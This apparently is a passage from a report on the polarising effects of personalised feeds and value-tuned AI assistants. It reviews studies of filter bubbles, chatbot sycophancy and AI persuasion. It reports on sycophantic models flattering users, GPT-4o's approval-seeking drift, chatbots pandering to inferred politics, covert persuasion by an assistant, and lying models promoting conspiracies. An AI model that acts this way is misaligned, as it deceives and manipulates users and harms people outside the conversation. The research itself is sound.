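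Eli Pariser named the worry about personalised feeds in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) summarises the idea as an algorithm guessing what a person would like to see and so isolating them among views they already hold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar concern in *#Republic* (2017), that information bubbles leave the public poorly informed and polarised.

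The full argument has three links:

- Personalised feeds narrow what people see.
- The narrowing changes what people think, or how they feel about the other side.
- These changes add up across a society.

A filter bubble is only the first link in the chain, and it could exist without changing anyone's mind, for instance if the people inside it already agreed with everything they saw. The second link, polarisation, can take two forms, which can occur independently. People's opinions on issues can move apart, or people can come to dislike those on the other political side, which researchers call affective polarisation.

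### Do feeds narrow what people see?

Americans on Facebook see more content from their own political side than from the other. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what the site's active adult users in the United States saw in the summer of 2020. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics, and the researchers rated Pages and groups by their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. But politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so much of the content from like-minded sources was presumably not political, such as family news and holiday photos.

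These figures don't show how much the algorithm contributed, because people choose their own friends and Pages. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, came closer to measuring this by moving some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. On Facebook, these users then saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the algorithm had been narrowing their feeds somewhat. But on both platforms, the chronological feed also contained more content from untrustworthy sources.

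X, formerly Twitter, does not fit the hypothesis neatly. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), several hundred users recorded the first 100 posts they would see with the algorithm on and off. Among Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political content from 5.4% to 9.3%, so they saw more from the other side. Among Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

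The mix of sources changed much more. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%, and the algorithm gave the larger boost to activists on the user's own side. A feed can therefore include more posts from the other side and still become more partisan. In an earlier Twitter experiment, described in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, posts picked by the algorithm left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. These were reactions to individual posts, so they may not have lasted.

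In 2018, the writer Zeynep Tufekci made a stronger accusation against YouTube, arguing in the *New York Times* that its recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos, an idea known as the "rabbit hole". Researchers have tested this with audits, in which bots or volunteers click through recommendations by a fixed rule, and with panel studies, which record what real people watch. Audits tended to find biased recommendations, while panel studies tended to find that people watched the kind of thing they also sought out elsewhere on the web. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither method shows what a person would have watched without the recommendations.

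Their own experiment used groups of four bots, each group copying one real person's viewing history. All four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about their tastes. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions instead: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

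preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the suggested videos

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have served them.

The result was positive for all three rules. It was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and large for heavy viewers of far-right channels. The gap stayed the same as the bots watched more videos. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the homepage.

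This is good evidence against the rabbit hole on YouTube since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm has little influence, because the real people had also been clicking on recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have shaped the tastes that the bots copied. The comparison also covered only 125 people, many of them heavy far-right viewers and none of them from the far left.

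### Why the answer depends on the method

Audits of the same site can contradict each other. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two audits of YouTube. One found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users. The other, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, traced recommendations among 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral ones.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides part of the explanation. The audit by Ledwich and Zaitsev, like several others, did not observe recommendations based on a viewer's history, so it could hardly have detected personalisation. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 bots that built up viewing histories. They concluded that YouTube directed right-wing accounts to ideologically extreme videos, but that extremity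 increased only slightly from one video to the next.

*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) simulates long-term users of a news recommender, with 40,000 labelled articles, and finds growing political polarisation. But simulated readers respond to articles however the model assumes, so the result only shows what would happen if people responded that way. Studies of actual services have found less dramatic results. The 2021 account of Pariser's idea also covers a study of Google News that found no strong evidence of a filter bubble, and one of a film site whose recommendations narrowed slightly over time.

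The studies of real users deserve the most weight, and they suggest that algorithms narrow some feeds modestly but that people's own choices account for most of the narrowing. This is only partly reassuring for AI assistants, because someone who follows mostly conservative accounts knows roughly what they have chosen, while a user may not know that their assistant has inferred a value profile for them.

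### Do narrower feeds change people's views?

Nyhan and colleagues tested the second link on 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 presidential election. Facebook ranked all content from like-minded sources lower, political or not, for a randomly chosen half of these users. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what that half saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning.

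The researchers then measured eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and none changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12. A shift of 0.03 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and a shift of 0.12 would move them to about the 55th. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans or people with low digital literacy, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

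That result is convincing for a moderate reduction in like-minded content. People in the treatment group still saw 92 like-minded posts on a typical day, down from 143, and they interacted with those posts at a higher rate. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test an increase, which they acknowledge might raise polarisation more than a reduction lowers it.

Guess and colleagues tested chronological feeds in the same period and also found no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues or political knowledge. The two experiments were part of a joint project between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, three experiments in the project changed what people saw without notably changing their attitudes. Meta could not block publication, and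 the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

Liu and colleagues made recommendations more one-sided, which the Facebook researchers had avoided doing. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side. After each video, viewers chose the next from four suggestions, and they could watch up to five videos in total. In the balanced version, two suggestions took each side, while in the slanted version, three took the same side as the video just watched.

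Compared with the balanced version, the slanted one raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but it rarely changed their opinions. The exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In a fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The two groups' views did not differ afterwards.

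The experiments were probably sensitive enough to detect persuasion. Nearly 9,000 people took part in the four studies, and the choice of a liberal or conservative first video shifted the views of moderates who then got slanted suggestions. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, so this design would miss any radicalisation that happens slowly over years of watching one-sided videos.

### Changes that did have an effect

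Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 4,965 users of X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who were switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed affective polarisation.

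Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, which may help explain the results from Facebook. With the algorithm on, more people began to follow conservative accounts (11.7%, compared with 8.0%), and followed accounts stay in the feed after the algorithm is switched off. A study that only switches an algorithm off could therefore find no effect even if switching it on had changed people's views. Another possible explanation is that the 24% of users who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

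Republicans and independents seem to have moved right, while Democrats barely moved. This was persuasion, but the filter-bubble hypothesis predicts that Democrats would move left as Republicans moved right. The gap between Democrats and the other two groups may have widened, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The direction of the shift also depended on what X's algorithm promoted at the time. In AI terms, the result looks more like the effect of a slanted default than the effect of many profiles.

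Changing how hostile the content was had the clearest effect on feelings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising, and they made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. A browser extension then moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

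Participants rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each effect to roughly three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but finding similar effects in opposite directions gives some support to both results. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

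A larger experiment has since found something similar. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people around the 2024 election. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value. A fourth added news from credible outlets with varied politics, and a fifth added posts that contradicted stereotypes about each party.

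Together, the five reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Only two had a significant effect on their own, one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting hostile ones. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one result at the 5% level could easily be due to chance. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and the size of the effect is in line with the results of Piccardi and of an earlier experiment by Levy. In Levy's experiment, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarised.

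Despite the improvement, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. They also spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but more on X.

### Can all of these results be right?

The experiments differed in what they changed and for how long:

| Experiment | Change to what people saw | Time | Effect on affective polarisation |
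|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | 3 months | None found |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | None found |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video suggestions | 23 minutes on average | None found |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None found |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 7 days | About 2 degrees in either direction |
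| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | 1.5 degrees less |

The type of change made to the feed explains the pattern better than the length of the experiment. One of the shortest experiments found an effect, and two of the longer ones didn't. A like-minded source might post a recipe or a fair summary of the other side's argument, but a post that celebrates violence against political opponents is likely to affect readers whoever wrote it. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third, but uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the posts they targeted by 91%.

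The positive and null results are also more similar than they sound. Stray and colleagues report a significant reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, which is about as large as some of the differences that Nyhan and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Whether researchers report an effect this small depends on sample size, the survey questions and some luck. These results show neither that a new ranking transforms people's politics within a few months nor that ranking can have no effect.

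The contrast between hostile posts and like-minded sources suggests that, for assistants, shared rules may matter more than the number of profiles. Two presets with opposite values that both describe opponents fairly could do less harm than a single default that describes them with contempt. This extrapolates from feeds, and some of what Piccardi and colleagues changed was the tone of political posts rather than the values behind them.

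### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Another problem with the 2020 results is that Facebook was changing its algorithm during the experiments. After the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment used the ordinary algorithm, so these measures changed the baseline for the comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticise Guess and colleagues for not reporting this.

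Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. With a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Suppose this fall was entirely due to the emergency measures, and that they applied throughout the experiment but only to the algorithmic feed. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59. Without the measures it would have had

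59 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 78

and the algorithm's advantage would have been about 22% instead of 41%. This probably overstates the correction, because the election came more than a month into the experiment, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are not public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. It means that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook. The usual algorithm might have produced a larger difference, but the criticism doesn't show that it would have polarised anyone. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could temporarily improve its algorithm. The same could happen in a trial of AI profiles that relied on a provider's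 cooperation, since the provider can update its model at any time.

### Do small effects add up across a society?

Small effects on individuals could still matter if they accumulate. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that Meta's experiments were not large enough to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation in the United States. It puts the effect of changing Facebook's ranking for 1.5 months at less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarisation across the country has grown by 1.1. If feeds added 0.03 every six weeks and none of it ever faded, they would produce the whole national increase in

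1.1 / 0.03 ≈ 37 periods

or about four and a half years. Effects on opinion usually do fade, so this is close to a worst case. But it shows that an effect too small for these experiments to detect could, in principle, become a large one.

Experiments on individuals also don't show what happens when everyone's feed changes. A participant with a new feed still has friends, journalists and politicians who use the old one. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage in everyone's feed, people who write for attention might write differently, and users who had become less hostile might share fewer hostile posts. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to make a platform-wide change more powerful than their experiment suggests. That seems plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and writers might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards. The experiment also couldn't alter feeds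 on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. The result fits their own explanation, because someone who leaves also stops seeing the accounts that the algorithm led them to follow. But studies like this can't show that personalisation was responsible, because people who leave a platform also give up the arguments, the adverts and the time they spent there.

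Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by roughly 0.6 degrees a year for about four decades. It was already rising long before anyone had a personalised feed, which is a reason to doubt that feeds are the main cause. Feeds may have added to a trend that had other causes. For the third link, nobody knows how much they added, because there is no comparable country without feeds to measure against.

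### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varied the number of profiles on offer. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues kept every feed personalised and added a new rule, which resembles changing an assistant's shared rules. Guess and colleagues came closest to comparing per-user tuning with a single default, but even chronological feeds differ between users, who follow different accounts. Nobody tested anything in between, such as a choice of three or eight ready-made feeds.

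The social harm from each added profile is therefore unknown. It might rise steadily as a menu gets longer, or most of it might come with the second profile, when people can first sort themselves into camps. It might also depend less on the number of profiles than on whether people choose them or the system infers them. To find out, a provider could randomly assign whole towns or groups of friends to a single default, a menu of three or eight value profiles, or per-user tuning, then measure people's opinions and their feelings about the other side over a year or more. Assigning scattered individuals instead would again miss how people influence each other.

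## Do chatbots that share a user's views change what the user believes?

Unlike a feed, an assistant can answer a user's objections within seconds. If the daughter tells it that a care home feels like abandonment, it can agree, disagree or ask what her father thinks, and then adapt to her reply. The results from feeds may therefore not apply to assistants.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who thought they were talking to a person, and the model persuaded them more. Many considered an AI's position fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

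An assistant that shares a user's views could have three effects, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the daughter leans towards keeping her father at home. The assistant may make her surer of this, which is confirmation. It may win her over to a view she didn't hold before, perhaps that the state should pay family carers, which is persuasion. Or it may never mention that her father qualifies for paid help, which leaves her less informed even if her opinions don't change. Most experiments measure only one of these effects. Nearly all vary what the chatbot argues, so they are better evidence about value profiles than about tone profiles.

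### Does agreement make people surer?

In an early experiment, reported in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a disputed topic, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay. Some used web search and others a chatbot, but both systems drew on the same balanced documents. The researchers scored how far each person's queries leaned towards the view they already held. These scores averaged 1.5% with web search and 15–16% with the chatbot. People wrote longer and more opinionated requests to the chatbot, and some asked for the arguments on their own side.

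In a second experiment, the chatbot was slanted for or against the user's view. The lean in people's queries was 43% with an agreeing chatbot, compared with 16% with a neutral one and about the same (12%) with an opposing one. Opinions changed much less. Users of the agreeing chatbot moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale, and the difference from the neutral chatbot was only borderline significant. The sessions averaged fewer than four queries, and the chatbots ran on an old version of GPT-4.

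Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested agreement more directly in three experiments with 3,285 people. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about cats and dogs. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the person's view and others to question it, and gave the rest no instructions. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the questioning one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

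The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed with it (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Attitudes diverged only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A friendly tone may therefore do little to harden opinions if the facts are balanced, but training a model for warmth can itself make it agree with false beliefs, as the earlier study of warm models found.

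One-sided facts can mislead a careful reader even if they are all true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this as a sampling problem, in which the system draws examples that fit the user's guess instead of examples that reflect the world. Suppose the daughter thinks it equally likely that people like her father do better at home or in a care home. Suppose also that 70% of relevant findings would favour home if home were better, and 30% if it weren't. After three findings in favour of home, her odds should be

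(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

which is about 93% confidence. But an assistant that searched only for such findings could produce three of them either way, so they should not have changed her mind at all.

Some evidence also suggests that agreement has little effect. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This conflicts with the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. One possible reason is that people who already feel strongly have little room to become surer. Even where agreement had an effect, it was only a few points after a short conversation.

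The evidence that being challenged moderates people's views is more consistent. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat with a chatbot about a polarised topic, such as gun regulation, or a non-political one. Those whose chatbot argued against them ended up with less extreme views. When the chatbot also accepted other positions and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. These additions are partly a matter of tone, so how an assistant disagrees may influence affective polarisation.

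### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

When a user asks about a personal conflict, an agreeable answer can also harm someone who isn't in the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models affirmed the writer in 51% of the cases where the human consensus did not.

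The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants more confident that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. One possible reason, according to the study's 2025 preprint, is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. Participants nonetheless trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show how many people would actually have apologised.

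Tone does not seem to explain the result. According to Fortune (2026), Lee told reporters that the team had made the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same, and that this made no difference.

If the daughter and her brother have fallen out over their father, and each uses a sycophantic assistant, both could become less willing to compromise. But an assistant can share a person's values without taking that person's side. An assistant with a "personal autonomy" preset could take seriously the daughter's wish to keep working and still ask how her brother sees the situation, or whether she has been fair to him.

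### How GPT-4o drifted towards approval

A system can become sycophantic without anyone choosing a sycophantic profile, as GPT-4o did after an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users reported that the model often echoed their assumptions and moods, and OpenAI acknowledged the problem within days. According to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay on political chatbots, the company said it would rely less on short-term feedback and on inferences about what users want.

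The usual training method makes this kind of drift easy because the reward model is trained on which answers people choose, not on why they choose them. An answer chosen for agreeing with people scores as well as one chosen equally often for its accuracy, so further training produces more agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who could choose among AI response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

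The April update changed the default, so many people saw the same problem and could compare examples. Per-user tuning could produce a separate drift for each person, which would be harder to notice and harder to distinguish from success, because a system that had learned someone's values and one that had learned to flatter that person could both get excellent ratings.

Some drift of this kind may already happen with politics. *AI Pandering* used language models to simulate users with various political outlooks who never stated their ideology. In conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view 60–90% of the time. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users. In effect, they inferred a value profile and let it affect how confidently they stated facts, which should follow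 a rule shared by all users. The effect was strongest for extreme personas, and real users may reveal their politics less clearly than simulated ones.

### How easily can a chatbot persuade someone?

People can also adopt a chatbot's slant when it conflicts with their own politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. PsyPost reports that participants tended to move towards the chatbot's side. Democrats who talked to the conservative version, for example, became more supportive of a typically conservative position. Presets may carry a similar risk, since someone who chooses "family duty" for its advice about parents might also adopt its position on taxes or immigration, if the provider gave it one.

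In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations, and found that AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it.

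Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI message. All four changed attitudes, but neither tailoring the message to the recipient nor having a conversation worked much better than one generic message. A detailed user profile may therefore not make an argument much more persuasive, which is some reassurance about per-user tuning. Tuning could still increase an assistant's influence by making people use it more often.

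Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a chosen topic, which they may rarely do at home. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more ordinary setting. They had 3,160 registered voters use an assistant they had built to resemble ChatGPT for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The rest used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

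| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per relevant conversation | 212 |
| Rise in belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect on the vote was too small to distinguish from zero, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

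One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treated group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people who received an argument because of the experiment:

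0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is double the original figure, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the covert arguments were brief, and some of it is probably due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone might have read a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the corresponding estimate was 0.14.

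The persuasive effect of a longer conversation can last. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

The covert assistant opposed its users, so the experiment does not measure the effect of an assistant agreeing with them for eight weeks. It also tested only one issue and one set of deliberately restrained instructions. But it suggests that a hidden slant has little effect on topics people rarely raise. The daughter's question about her father is more like the open conversation, because she asks for advice on the contested issue itself and may read several long replies. Value profiles might therefore have their largest effect in a small number of important conversations.

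### Do people end up less informed?

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* also mentions research, without naming a study, in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics but learned less from them. The preference is well supported. In all three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones. The evidence that people learn less is weaker.

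Ordinary chatbots seem to inform people reasonably well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that around one in eight British voters consulted chatbots at election time, and that there was little evidence this made people less informed. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to answer questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, Google or no assistance. ChatGPT users learned more than people without assistance and about as much as Google users. However, neither result shows how a chatbot with a deliberate political slant would perform.

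*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) came closer to testing a menu of two political presets. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to check news headlines. The chatbots had different political personas and news sources, but both had to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. In one experiment, 412 Americans used both chatbots. In another, 293 people chose between them after seeing examples of their sources. In that experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

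Both chatbots generally improved people's judgment. In the first experiment, a correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78. Whether the chatbot shared the user's politics made little difference, except that true but politically unwelcome headlines gained less trust when the user saw the chatbot as distant. Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by 0.96 and raised trust in false ones by 0.45.

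The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88–91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80–86%. The difference may come from the permitted news sources or from how the model played each role. People who chose the right-leaning chatbot got somewhat less accurate information, which a shared rule on accuracy should prevent.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models allowed to lie could raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory.

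### What would a declared menu change?

A declared menu would do most to reduce covert persuasion. If the daughter has chosen "family duty", she knows which values the advice starts from, and outsiders can test whether the preset matches its description. This is especially useful when she agrees with the slant, because people seem bad at noticing a slant they share. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. By contrast, Velez and colleagues found that people detected even a restrained slant against their own views and became less willing to keep using the assistant.

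But people can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still change their minds. Participants in the open conversation about basic income recognised the attempt and changed their views much more than those who received covert arguments. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another experiment with over 1,500 Americans, in which labelling policy messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. The label told readers who wrote the messages but not which way they were slanted, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a menu of value profiles.

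A menu of presets would leave most of the confirmation in place, and might add to it, since many people would pick the preset closest to their own views. The system could also keep quietly guessing those views unless the provider turned that off. One-sided facts seem to harden opinions more than validation does, so a more direct remedy would be to require every preset to include the main facts against its own recommendation. The "family duty" preset could still recommend keeping the father at home, but it would have to explain the risk of another fall.

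Such a rule would also help with the loss of information, which a label cannot fix. The daughter may know that an adviser favours one side and still not know what it left out. Egorov and Sonin (2026) reach a related result with a theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. More sophisticated users may interpret slanted advice better, but the communication itself can get worse. Their model also gives a reason not to assume that like-minded advice is always the most distorted, since the political distortion matters most when a person's preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions.

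A menu could inform people better than a single slanted assistant if they used it to hear other views. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot that represented the other party about environmental policy. Their estimates of the other side's opinions became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they rated the other side 4.3 degrees warmer out of 100. But the researchers had told them to find out how the other side thinks, and few people may choose a preset they have already rejected without being asked to. A provider could put a button under each answer to show how another profile would respond.

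## What does research on the number of political parties suggest?

Voters have long chosen between ready-made bundles of values, so research on parties concerns values rather than tone. A party offers its positions on tax, immigration, schools and care for the old as one package, and many of its voters agree with only part of it. They are in the same position as a daughter who likes the "family duty" preset's advice about parents but not its advice about marriage. Political scientists have counted parties in dozens of countries and studied the effects of having few or many, but nobody has done this for menus of value profiles.

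### Counting parties by size

A simple count treats a party with one seat like a party with 200. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, needed a count that reflects size to study whether having many parties destabilises a political system. They developed the effective number (N), which this report used earlier for Bing Chat's tones, and based it on each party's share of the votes or seats. Squaring the shares makes small parties count for very little. Four parties with a quarter of the seats each give an N of 4. Taagepera and Grofman (1985), in *Rethinking Duverger's Law*, point out that six parties with 35%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% also give 4. One party with 49% and many others with 2% or less give about 4 too, although politics in that country would feel very different.

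Now take an invented AI menu on which the default gets 90% of use and four presets get 2.5% each:

1 / (0.90² + 4 × 0.025²) = 1 / 0.8125 ≈ 1.23

The menu has five options, but use is almost as concentrated as if it had one. However, when a default is this dominant, the effective number depends almost entirely on the default's share. It would be 1.22 if a single preset took the whole remaining 10%, and still only about 1.23 if forty presets shared it equally. Among the people who left the default, who could number ten million on a service with 100 million users, the effective number is 4. A provider would learn more from looking separately at the default's share and the effective number of the other presets.

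Trinity College Dublin's guide to the measure warns against using it as a stand-in for the actual number of parties. The measure also doesn't account for whether the parties differ. Grofman and Kline's *How many political parties are there, really?* proposes a companion measure that uses parties' positions to count ideologically distinct groupings. The same correction matters for AI menus. If four presets would all give the daughter much the same advice, they amount to one value profile, however evenly people use them.

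### Why some countries have two parties and others five

The best-known explanation is Duverger's law, which the French political scientist Maurice Duverger proposed in the 1950s. It holds that plurality elections, in which each district elects one member and the candidate with the most votes wins, favour competition between two parties. A party that comes third everywhere wins few seats or none, which Duverger called the mechanical effect. Its supporters notice, and many switch to the large party they dislike less, which he called the psychological effect.

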